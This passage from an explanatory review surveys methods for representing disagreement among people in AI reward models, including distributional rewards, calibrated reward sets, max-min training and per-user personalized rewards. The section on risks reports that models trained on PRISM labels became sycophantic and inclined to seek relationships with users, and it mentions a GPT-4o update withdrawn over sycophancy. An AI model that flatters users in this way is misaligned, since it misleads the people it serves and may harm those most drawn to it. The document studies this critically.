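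Several features make the dataset more useful than earlier ones for studying disagreement. It records which labeler made each choice, and half of the labelers made at least 67 comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the labeler's explanation of the choice.

The labelers are less representative than the people in the survey. A labeling company hired them, and all needed some English because the instructions were in English and the researchers wanted to check the explanations. Most had degrees, and 69% of those in India were men. Labelers over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers ran a second round of hiring to correct some of these imbalances, and identified a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches each country on age, gender and ethnicity,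 but not on education.

The prompts that many people judged also avoid the most contested subjects. The researchers had Llama write these prompts and told it to leave out politics, health, hate speech and human rights, among other things. Labelers could raise such subjects in their own prompts, but usually only one person judged the responses to those. The dataset therefore covers everyday disagreements better than disagreements like the one over the pet owner's question about physical discipline.

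### Within countries and between them

The Meta survey suggests that, at least for everyday prompts, what people want from a chatbot differs little between countries such as India and France, and that a separate model for each country would not solve much of the problem. People's scores on Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions, which are known for separating countries, followed much the same pattern in all five countries. The large differences were between people in the same country. Noise in individual scores accounts for some of that, since it widens the spread within a country but mostly averages out across 3,000 people.

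The choice of questions strongly affects the results. The World Values Survey asks about God, abortion and national pride, while the Meta survey used requests for productivity tips and travel advice. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used questions on values and opinions, closer to those in the World Values Survey. It compared the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries, almost all European, with those of ten models, and measured how closely each person's answers matched each model's.

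Country mattered more in this study, explaining between 7% and 28% of the variation in how well people matched a model. That was at least as much as 15 personal characteristics, including education, income and religion, explained together. Swedes matched the models best and Bulgarians worst. Adjusting the samples so that every country had a similar mix of people hardly reduced the differences between countries. But country and personal characteristics together explained only 28% to 43% of the variation, so the rest was noise or differences between people who were alike in all these respects. When Wightman and colleagues restricted the comparison to 21 questions about basic personal values, country explained much less for most models.

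These figures describe how people answer survey questions, not which model responses they prefer. Someone who calls religion important may still want a secular explanation of grief. The figures do bear on an older dispute that Wightman and colleagues summarize. Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues replied a decade later that nations remain powerful cultural units. Both can be right if countries differ on public questions such as gay rights while their citizens differ from one another on almost everything.

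*PLURAL* (2026) argues that earlier datasets mostly record preferences about generic chatbot responses rather than the cultural values behind them. It introduces a synthetic dataset for 20 countries, generated from people's answers to value surveys. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged that models trained on this dataset represented their national values better than the alternatives did.

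How much tailoring responses to each country helps an individual depends on how divided the country is. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another want a religious condolence, and the countries are equally large. A single response for everyone would suit 50% of people, and a separate response for each country would suit 60%. A chatbot that learns what each user wants could suit nearly everyone, and most of the gain over a single response would come from accommodating differences within the countries.

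Dividing people into finer groups would narrow the gap, but perhaps not by much. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between labelers. It also cites work that found systematic differences by age, gender, race and education, for instance in what people consider offensive. So a user's profile gives a chatbot some evidence about what they want, but for a grieving stranger, the answer to one question about their beliefs is probably stronger evidence.

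## Training experiments that represent a divided population

A chatbot often knows nothing about the person using it, so it can't tailor its responses to them. The developer can still represent disagreement between people by training the reward model to predict more than one number for each response. Researchers have tried several ways to do this. Some experiments use real labelers, while others use disagreement that the researchers constructed, which is tidier than real disagreement.

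### A range of rewards for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a remedy for hidden context that they call distributional preference learning. The reward model outputs a range of possible rewards for each response, along with how likely each one is. In the simpler version, this range is a bell curve, and the network outputs its mean μ and its standard deviation s. The predicted chance of picking A over B is the chance that a random draw from A's curve is higher than a random draw from B's. For a label that favors A, the loss is

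loss = −ln Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. To predict a 70 to 30 split, the fraction in brackets has to be about 0.52. A gap of 0.52 between the means does this if the combined spread is 1, and so does a gap of 5.2 if the combined spread is 10.

The other version, called categorical, divides the reward scale into evenly spaced values and gives each value a probability. Unlike a bell curve, it can represent a response that half of people love and the other half hate.

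Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on the public dataset from Anthropic's early chatbot. For half of the comparisons, labelers had picked the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half they had picked the less harmful one. The researchers mixed the two halves without telling the reward model which was which. They then calculated how much of the variation in reward the text explains:

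r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of s²)

The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 when trained on the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone, but only 0.53 on the mixture. This drop shows that something missing from the text affected the labels. The categorical model followed the same pattern with lower values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the two types of model give such different values for the same data, an r² is informative only when compared with others from the same type.

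### A cautious reading of the range

The researchers then used the range to make the reward model more careful. They took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, known as jailbreaks, and paired a safe response to each with a harmful one. A reward model fails on a prompt if it gives the harmful response the higher reward. The cautious reading replaces the average reward with a very pessimistic one, the value that the response has only a 1% chance of falling below. For a bell curve, that is

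μ − 2.33 · s

A response with a mean of 2 and a spread of 3 then scores about −5, while a refusal with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5 scores about −0.2, so the refusal ranks higher.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
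| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, read cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, read cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the best result, the failure rate fell from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell by two percentage points. All of the improvement comes from the cautious reading, since both new models did worse than the standard one when the researchers used their average rewards. The researchers tested only the reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how a chatbot trained on these rewards would behave.

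More importantly for disagreement between people, the dataset mixed two labeling aims, not two groups with different values. The labelers might all have agreed that a bomb recipe is both informative and dangerous. Caution works well here because a wide range usually means that a response is helpful but harmful. A religious condolence that some people treasure and others dislike would also have a wide range, so caution would count against it too. Developers could instead review the responses with wide ranges, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also suggest.

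### How far the range can be trusted

Comparisons don't fully determine the range. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* notes that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A common factor cancels out of r², but the factor can differ between prompts, as the zero point of an ordinary reward can.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* sets the scale with two extra judgments of each response, whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the low bar, "acceptable", is at 0 and the high bar, "good", is at 1. If 80% of people find a condolence at least acceptable and 40% find it good, the only bell curve that fits has a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.91. If 60% find another condolence at least acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean is 1.0 and its standard deviation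 is 3.9. The second condolence is slightly better on average but divides people far more. A comparison between the two could not have shown how much more it divides them.

On four public datasets, this method beat the alternatives both at modeling preferences and in the training that followed. The datasets did not include the extra judgments from people, so these came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. The results therefore show that the method works technically, but they are weaker evidence that its ranges match how people vary.

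A bell curve also has only one peak, however wide it is. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses a more flexible network that can predict several peaks, and the network did so more often for responses on which human scores differed more. Even an accurate range doesn't show whether people really differ or disagreed only because they had to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines this distinction.

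### Several reward models that vote

A range describes one response at a time. It doesn't say whether the people who like a religious condolence are also the ones who like a religious answer about marriage. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern and colleagues instead train a small set of reward models, each with a consistent ranking of its own, and give each model a weight. The weights add up to 1. On any pair of responses, each model votes for the one it scores higher, and the predicted share for A is the total weight of the models that vote for A. The set is calibrated if these predicted shares match the shares of people, and the error is the average of

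(predicted share − actual share)²

In the earlier 70 to 30 split, a single reward model puts all the weight on the condolence it scores higher, so it predicts 100% for A, and its error is 0.3², or 0.09. Two models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 that score different condolences higher have no error. On other pairs, though, these two models can only predict 0%, 30%, 70% or 100%. If people split 55 to 45, the closest prediction is 70%, with an error of about 0.02.

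A larger set can make finer predictions, and it doesn't have to be very large. Suppose a developer could draw 25 people at random and copy each one's preferences into a reward model. The expected error would be at most 1/(4 × 25), or 0.01, whether the population was a village or the world. Halpern and colleagues prove a result of this kind, but they also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, unless P = NP. In practice they build the set one model at a time:

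1. Train the first reward model to match the recorded shares.
2. Calculate how far the current set's predictions are from those shares on every pair.
3. Train another model on these errors, add it to the set and readjust all the weights.
4. Repeat the last two steps.

In the 70 to 30 case, the first model votes for A and overshoots by 0.3, which pushes the second model toward B.

The researchers tested this on four datasets, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and up to eight reward models. Three of the datasets had labels from people, and the fourth, PersonalLLM, had scores from other models. On new prompts, sets of two to four reward models had a lower error than the best possible single one, which would always pick the response the majority prefers. Improvement leveled off at about six reward models.

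The comparison depends on counting votes. An ordinary reward model can represent a 70 to 30 split with a reward gap of 0.85, and the model would have had no error if the researchers had read that gap as a probability. They ignored the gap on the grounds that policies mostly follow the ordering of the rewards. This is roughly right for the weak KL penalties used with early language models, under which a policy with the same reward gap would have chosen A more than 99.99% of the time.

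Beating a single voter also doesn't prove that the set has found real points of view. Suppose four labelers each flip a coin to judge each pair, so there are no points of view to find. A model that always correctly predicted which response would get more votes would have an average error of 0.125, while two models that always contradict each other, with equal weights, would have an average error of 0.0625. Halpern and colleagues show that their models rank responses differently from one another, which rules out near-copies. But since different populations can produce the same shares, a reward model in the set need not correspond to any group that exists.

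A developer could train a separate policy on each reward model. The developer could then show users several answers, let users choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. For highly contested subjects, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population.

### Matching the shares directly

A model can learn to reproduce a population's split without rewards. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters directly on the shares of Americans who gave each answer to survey questions. On questions the model had not seen, the average distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13, where zero is a perfect match. Adjusting the original model's confidence by the same factor on every question was alone enough to reduce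 the distance to 0.17, so poorly judged confidence accounted for much of the difference between the original and trained models. Training also had side effects that were hard to predict. For example, a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively.

Matching the overall shares can also hide serious mistakes about who holds which view. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two equally large groups, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' shares still correctly predicts that 50% of people overall choose A. A developer who wants to know whether a model represents a minority therefore has to measure that minority separately.

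### Sorting labelers into groups

If the records show who gave each label, a developer can look for groups of labelers who make similar choices. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, did this with a loop that starts from a fixed number of reward models, one for each group:

1. Assign each labeler to the reward model that makes that person's recorded choices most probable.
2. Refit each reward model on the labels of the people assigned to it.
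3. Repeat until the assignments stop changing.

This is a form of the expectation-maximization algorithm, a standard method for fitting a mixture. It needs several labels from each person. Suppose one reward model gives each of a labeler's choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each a probability of 0.4. One choice is only 1.75 times as likely under the first model as under the second, but ten choices together are about 270 times as likely (1.75¹⁰). The developer also has to decide how many groups to look for.

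Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 60 labelers in two equal groups, each with its own written preferences. After four rounds, the loop had put every labeler in the correct group. This result is encouraging but not surprising, because everyone in a group had the same instructions. Real people may be harder to group, since two people can share views on religion and differ about how long a response should be.

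The simplest way to use the groups is to give each its own reward model. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried this with 21 of the real labelers who compared Reddit summaries. They learned a short list of numbers to represent each labeler, used these lists to sort the labelers into two clusters, and trained a reward model for each cluster. The two models picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, versus 52.1% for a single model shared by all the labelers.

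All three figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and far below the 72% agreement between two labelers on that project. The reward models had learned very little about summaries, so their tiny advantage is almost no evidence about clustering. The data was also a poor choice, because the project had trained its labelers to agree with the researchers. Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary.

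### Putting the worst-off group first

Separate rewards still leave a problem if everybody has to use the same chatbot. Chakraborty and colleagues chose to maximize the reward of whichever group is doing worst, an egalitarian rule that they took from social choice theory. The policy maximizes

(lowest average reward of any group) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At each step, the software finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to increase that group's reward, so the favored group can change during training.

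Suppose 70% of people value the secular condolence at 1 and the religious one at 0, while the other 30% have the opposite values. Ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy under this rule writes each condolence half of the time, so both groups get 0.5. A policy that always wrote the secular one would give the majority 1 and the minority nothing. The rule therefore costs the majority half of what it could have had, and the average across everybody falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The size of the groups makes no difference, so a minority of 1% would have the same effect. (*MPO* (2025) relates the rule to maximizing a weighted average of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to be as unfavorable as possible. In this example, that means equal weights.)

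The rule looks much better when a good compromise exists. If both groups value a warm, neutral condolence at 0.8, the policy always writes it, and the majority gives up only 0.2.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on movie reviews with GPT-2, an old and small language model. A classifier and a length rule simulated a population in which 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. The policy trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews but ignored length, while the max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. The larger test used a model with 7 billion parameters and labelers simulated by GPT-4, which also judged how often each policy beat the original model. The table averages the results over three pairs of groups.

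| Training | Majority's win rate | Minority's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, 2 to 1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, 6 to 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

With a single reward, a minority outnumbered ten to one preferred the original model to the trained one more often than not. The max-min policy avoided this without visibly hurting the majority. Part of the difference may come from the data, because the researchers ran the clustering on groups of equal size. Compared with a single reward trained on equal groups, the max-min policy's advantage for the minority shrinks to about four percentage points, or about two of the 50 prompts used in each comparison. The experiment was also not a hard test of the method, because a review can be both positive and short. Preferences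 that conflict, such as whether a condolence should include a prayer, would be harder to satisfy.

The paper presents its theoretical result as an impossibility theorem for a single reward. The theorem shows that a policy trained on the pooled labels must fall short of the ideal policy for a group with distinctive preferences, and that the shortfall grows as the group's share of the labels shrinks. The max-min method also produces one policy for everybody, so it can't give each group its ideal policy and only divides the shortfall differently among the groups.

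A more serious difficulty is that comparisons never reveal the zero point of anybody's rewards. In the example of the two condolences, adding 1 to the minority's value for both would not change the minority's choices, but the majority would then always be the worse-off group, and the best policy would write the secular condolence every time. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group has to decide how to align the groups' reward scales before using the labels to identify that group.

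### Labels from different social groups

Experiments with simulated groups don't show how much it matters which real people supply the labels. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five chatbot responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The prompts all concerned gender, and the responses came from a model with no safety filter, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a believer in patriarchy. People rated the same response differently in about 85% of cases.

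Some of the differences were associated with gender, race and politics. The paper reports that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds. If 40% of women called a response toxic, about 35% of men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals.

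The researchers then used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group's ratings at a time. They gave the groups in each comparison equal numbers of ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to score the models' outputs from 0 to 1. Toxicity scores were 0.035 lower after training on women's ratings than after training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on white participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

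So the choice of labelers affects the trained model, but the effects are small. One reason may be that people within each group disagreed considerably. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates toxicity and emotional awareness. If a model trained on Black participants' ratings scores lower for emotional awareness, the model might be worse, or those participants might value something that GPT-4o-mini's scores don't capture. The experiment didn't test whether members of any group preferred the model trained on their group's ratings.

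Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement, this time using everyone's toxicity ratings.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The most common one for each response | −0.158 |
| One for each response, picked at random | −0.146 |
| Only those where everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than a majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The table supports that with some qualifications, because keeping every rating also provides more training examples, while keeping only unanimous ratings leaves few. Comparing the average with the majority vote is fairer, because each leaves one rating per response. But with about three people using a five-point scale, there is often no most common rating,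 and the researchers broke ties at random, which may be why the majority vote did hardly better than picking one person's rating.

The experiment also measured success on a single scale that everybody was supposed to share. It shows that averaging opinions about toxicity gives a better signal than discarding some of them, but a toxicity score doesn't measure whether the trained models served people who disagreed with the average. Still, the gap between averaging and voting was twice as large as the gap between women's and men's ratings, so how a developer combines ratings can matter more than who gives them.

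### One disagreement under different aims

These methods have different aims, so a developer can't choose between them on accuracy alone. In the college-admissions example, 80% of students lose 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions grants and 20% gain 10. Always mentioning grants is worth 1.2 units per student on average, but a single reward fitted to the students' choices favors leaving grants out.

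A reward model that predicted the full range of values would show that the grants matter enormously to some students. But if the developer then applied the cautious reading, the chatbot would still leave the grants out, because the pessimistic value of mentioning them is −1 and the value of leaving them out is 0. This kind of caution protects people from harm but not from missing a large benefit.

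A calibrated set of reward models would give 20% of its weight to mentioning the grants. If the chatbot picked a model at random for each conversation, it would mention them to one student in five, regardless of need. The average value would be 0.24.

What the max-min rule favors depends on the starting point the developer sets for each group. If everyone starts at 0, mentioning the grants leaves the richer students at −1, so the rule favors omitting the grants. But if the poorer students start 20 units lower because college is harder for them to afford, mentioning the grants raises the worst-off group from −20 to −10, so the rule favors mentioning them. The second approach seems closer to what people usually mean by protecting the worst-off, but it relies on a fact about students' lives that comparisons between two responses don't contain.

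Serving each group separately gives the highest average, 2 units, because the poorer students hear about the grants and the other students don't have to. To do this, the chatbot has to know which kind of student is asking.

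## Training experiments that fit a reward to each person

A college-admissions chatbot could learn which students want to hear about grants by fitting a reward to each student's own choices, but this takes many labels. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, and hardly anybody would make that many to set up a chatbot. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe the trade-off. Pooling everyone's labels gives a stable estimate of a reward that may not suit any one person, while fitting each person separately aims at the right reward but gives an estimate that is mostly noise.

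### A personal mix of shared components

The usual way out is to assume that people care about the same few qualities and differ only in how much weight they give each one. Person i's reward is then

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 · R_1(x, y) + w_i2 · R_2(x, y) + … + w_iB · R_B(x, y)

Each R is a component, a score that a shared network computes from the prompt x and the response y. The w's are person i's weights. Everyone's labels help train the network, so one person's labels only have to determine that person's B weights.

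*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) borrows from recommendation systems, which use other users' choices to predict a user's tastes across a whole catalog. Because a catalog has a fixed list of items, each item can have its own stored scores. A chatbot can write an endless number of responses, so the components of the reward have to compute scores from the text of each response.

Suppose there are two components, brevity and warmth, and a user's weights add up to 1. If w is the weight on warmth, 1 − w is left for brevity. A new user, whose w could be anything from 0 to 1, makes three choices:

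1. One response is 1 point warmer and the other is 1 point briefer. The user picks the warmer one, so w > 1 − w, which puts w above 0.5.
2. One response is 1 point warmer and the other is 3 points briefer. The user picks the briefer one, so w < 3(1 − w), which puts w below 0.75.
3. One response is 2 points warmer and the other is 3 points briefer. The user picks the warmer one, so 2w > 3(1 − w), which puts w above 0.6.

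Three choices have narrowed this user's w to between 0.6 and 0.75. Even if those choices had been about travel plans, the range would still predict that this user prefers a warm condolence to an equally good brief one. If one response in a pair had been both warmer and briefer, every user would have picked it, so the choice would not have narrowed the range.

Real users waver, so each choice is only a hint. With a choice sharpness of 1, a user whose w is 0.8 picks the warmer response in the first comparison 65% of the time, and a user whose w is 0.2 does so 35% of the time. Bose and colleagues therefore look for the weights that make all of a new user's choices most probable. They keep the components fixed and minimize the sum of

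loss = −ln σ( w · [R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected)] )

where w and R now stand for the full lists of weights and component scores. This is the ordinary reward-model loss with only a handful of numbers left to fit.

Park and colleagues analyze how many labels such a method needs. One part of their error bound shrinks as the total number of labels grows. Another part shrinks only as the number of labels per person grows, but it depends on the number of components, which they assume is far smaller than the number of features the network starts from. If the assumption about shared components holds, labels from many people can therefore make up for most of the labels that one person doesn't supply.

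### Inferring a user from past choices

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) summarized each person's preferences in a hidden vector, z, which is a short list of numbers. An encoder network takes in several comparisons that one person has labeled and produces a bell curve for each number, with the curve's width representing uncertainty. The reward model takes in the response and a sample of z drawn from these curves. Training adjusts both networks so that z helps predict the same person's labels, and a KL penalty discourages z from carrying information that doesn't help.

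Comparisons don't determine the scale of a reward, so different values of z produced rewards on very different scales, which made it hard to train one policy on all of them. The researchers replaced each reward with a Borda score calculated separately for each person, which avoids combining the preferences of people who disagree.

The language experiments used simulated users and two older models, GPT-2 and Llama 2. In one dataset, two users agreed about the best and worst of four kinds of pet but disagreed about the middle two. On the disputed comparisons, a single reward predicted 63% of choices and variational preference learning predicted all of them. In another dataset, one user always picked the more helpful response and the other always picked the more honest one. The Llama 2 version of variational preference learning predicted 76% of choices, compared with 47% for a single reward.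 With four types of user, the GPT-2 version predicted 61%, compared with 53% for a single reward.

A single reward could hardly have beaten 50% in the test with two users, because the researchers had removed the pairs on which the users agreed. The test shows that a handful of answers (the researchers compare it to a survey of two to eight questions) can reveal which of two known types a user belongs to, but it gives little evidence of how often that would matter. The method was fairly robust to wrong answers. It still beat a single reward when the researchers flipped a quarter of a user's answers, and did about as well as a single reward when they flipped half, which makes the answers uninformative.

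Poddar and colleagues also had the software look for the set of questions whose answers should reduce the uncertainty about z the most. On simulated robot tasks, this method reached the same performance with half as many questions. The example of brevity and warmth works the same way. After two choices, w lay between 0.5 and 0.75, and the third comparison had its tipping point at 0.6, near the middle of that range.

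### A learned vector for each labeler

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, tried the idea on labels from real people. They gave each labeler a vector of learned numbers, called a user embedding, and placed it in front of the text as if it were an extra word. In the version that worked best, the vector is the sum of a part that everybody shares and a personal offset, and a newcomer gets only the shared part.

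The data came from the ten most active labelers in a set of comparisons of Reddit summaries, who had supplied 23,292 labels. A single reward predicted 60.3% of these labelers' choices on new comparisons, and the personal rewards predicted 61.7%. Accuracy improved about as much, from 59.2% to 60.7%, for labelers who were not in the training data and about whom the model had no personal information. So the improvement may have little to do with information about who the labeler was. When the researchers trained only on the personal half of the loss, without the half that ignores identity, accuracy fell to 58.6%, below that of a single reward.

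The summary data was unlikely to show large gains from fitting a reward to each person, because its labelers had been trained to agree. Bose and colleagues got larger gains from some of the same data, and still larger gains on PRISM, whose participants had no such training. They froze the internal features of an existing reward model and learned only the components and the weights. Their rows in the table cover people whose labels were not used to train the components.

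| Experiment | People tested | Labels per person | Single reward | Personal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 10 | about 2,300 | 60.3% | 61.7% |
| Bose and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 20 | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Bose and colleagues, PRISM | 643 | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

A gain of ten percentage points is large for four labels, and it is an average over 20 random splits of the data. Variational preference learning scored only 58.2% on the same people. The advantage on Reddit summaries is less robust. The personal rewards scored 66.2% there, using components trained on 100 labels from each of 20 other labelers. With 150 labels from each, the single reward improved to 64.3% and the personal rewards only to 66.7%. Much of the original gap was therefore due to a shortage of data.

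Several 2026 papers try to make the weights more reliable when labels are scarce. *One Adapts to Any* learns a shared starting point so that a few labels are enough. *Personalize at Test Time*, which deals with images, splits each user's weights into a population average and a personal deviation. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* criticizes earlier methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation and treating uncertain estimates as reliable. *Using Context Is Not Enough* updates part of the reward model itself from the user's own choices.

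### Why the labelers have to differ

Disagreement between labelers is a problem when fitting a single reward to everyone, but it allows a network to learn the separate components that labelers' rewards share. Suppose every labeler gives brevity and warmth equal weight. Their choices then depend only on the sum of the two, so the network can't separate them from the data. If one labeler instead gives brevity 80% of the weight and warmth 20%, and another does the reverse, their choices depend on two different sums, and the network can learn both components.

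Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, proves that learning is fast if and only if users' weights vary enough to cover, taken together, every direction that could change somebody's best response. The proof assumes a fixed set of users and one clearly best response for each user and prompt. When the condition holds, a learner that always acts on its current estimates loses only a limited amount of reward in total, however long it runs. Otherwise, the loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions, for any learner in a broad class.

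Going from a thousand interactions to a million only doubles that minimum loss. Kang's main simulation had ten users who varied enough to meet the condition, and most of the mistakes came early, as the theorem predicts. The simulation illustrates this favorable case but doesn't test what happens when users vary too little to meet the condition.

In practice, the network may never learn a component that a later user needs. If nobody on a labeling team cares whether a condolence is religious, the network can't learn to score that quality from the team's labels. When a believer later starts using the chatbot, the reward fitted to that person can depend only on qualities the network did learn, such as brevity and warmth. Two condolences that are equally brief and warm then get the same reward, however many comparisons the believer makes. Park and colleagues rule this out by assuming that people's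 weights span every dimension, but a developer with 40 similar contractors can't make that assumption.

### Directions from anonymous labels

All these methods need to know which labels came from the same person, but many datasets don't record this. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need this information. It represents each behavior as a point in a space and, for every comparison, takes the difference between the chosen point and the rejected one. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most. A new user answers some questions, and the method gives more weight to the directions that better predict the answers.

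Reversing a label only flips the sign of a difference, which hardly changes the directions if the crowd is evenly divided. So the directions mostly reflect how the recorded behaviors differ from one another, and the method finds a new user's preference mainly from that user's own answers. This is why it can work without a record of who gave each label.

In six simulated control tasks, such as driving and kitchen work, the method predicted between 72% and 94% of a user's choices from anonymous training labels, compared with 50% to 76% for a single reward. Good predictions didn't always lead to good behavior. When users wanted one of two kitchen tasks, the anonymous version predicted 90% of choices, but the robot trained on its rewards succeeded only 33% of the time. With a version that was given each labeler's identity, the robot succeeded 83% of the time. With four possible tasks, the success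 rates were 5% for the anonymous version and 66% for the other. Each simulated user wanted exactly one thing, so their disagreements were much simpler than the ones people have about condolences.

### A blind test with the same people

Predicting people's choices is a step short of giving them a chatbot they like better. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested the second directly. They invited back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, two years after those people had rated responses. Each participant talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

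- an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters
- the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM labels pooled together
- the same model after training with the user embeddings of Li and colleagues, set to that participant
- a Llama model whose instructions included a description of the participant

Participants preferred both models trained on PRISM labels to the other two, but the personal version was only marginally better than the pooled one. Leqi Liu, one of the method's developers, also worked on the test that found this small advantage.

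One possible reason for the small margin is that people's tastes changed in two years. Another is that the pooled model could adapt somewhat to each user, because what people ask reveals some of what they want, and the model had learned from a varied population. The result does not directly contradict the ten-point gain that Bose and colleagues found on PRISM, since they used a different method and only predicted choices between existing responses. But the small margin is consistent with a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues, cited by Kang, in which rewards without personalization often matched or beat personal ones, both at predicting choices and in the quality of the resulting responses.

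Kirk and colleagues also repeated the whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real participants did, but they agreed with individuals' judgments far less than those individuals agreed with their own. They also raised different topics, resembled one another more than real people do, and favored responses in certain positions on the screen.

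This weakens much of the earlier evidence. For instance, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a dataset in which GPT-4o simulated 1,500 people from their PRISM profiles. Another model rewrote responses to suit one of these people, and the researchers kept only controversial prompts. A method that does well on this data has learned to predict the choices GPT-4o makes when given a person's profile, on pairs built to bring out differences in preference.

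### Where the gains would fall

Fitting a reward to each person can't add much where people agree. In a test with simulated users, Bose and colleagues found that personal rewards gained 7.4 percentage points over a single shared reward when the users differed sharply, and 2.8 points when they were more alike.

A small average gain can hide a large benefit on a few prompts. Suppose people split 95 to 5 on nine tenths of prompts and 60 to 40 on the rest. A single reward that always matches the majority preference is right 91.5% of the time, so perfect personal rewards could add 8.5 percentage points. Nearly half of that gain would come from the contested tenth. A developer who looks only at the average might decide against personalization, although it would matter a good deal to some users, such as a believer asking about a funeral.

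### Risks to users and to other people

The first drawback is reduced privacy. A high weight on a religious component reveals something about a user's faith, even if the user never mentioned it. Training on anonymous labels protects the people who provided them but not a new user, whose answers the system still needs. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, participants were more favorable to methods that ask people for their preferences than to methods that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. Asking also makes privacy easier to protect, because the user at least knows what the system has learned. Since the components stay fixed, a developer could in principle keep each user's weights on that user's device.

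Flattery is a documented risk. The models trained on PRISM labels became more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People reward these traits in a short test, but Kirk and colleagues worry about the effects over a longer period. Personal rewards are not the sole cause, because the pooled model changed in the same way, and sycophancy also led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. But a reward that weights agreement separately for each person would produce the most flattery for the users who like it most, and they may be the people it harms most.

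A personal reward could also harden a user's existing views. If someone keeps choosing responses that lean one way, their weights shift, and the chatbot writes more responses of that kind. Once all the candidates lean the same way, the labels would not show a change of mind. This effect is inferred from how the method works and is not an observed result. The sessions in PRISM-X lasted 52 minutes on average, too short to show whether it happens.

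A chatbot that suits each of its users may never show any of them that other people disagree. Wu and Bodhwani make the related point that accurate predictions for individual users don't show that a system covers the range of views in a population.

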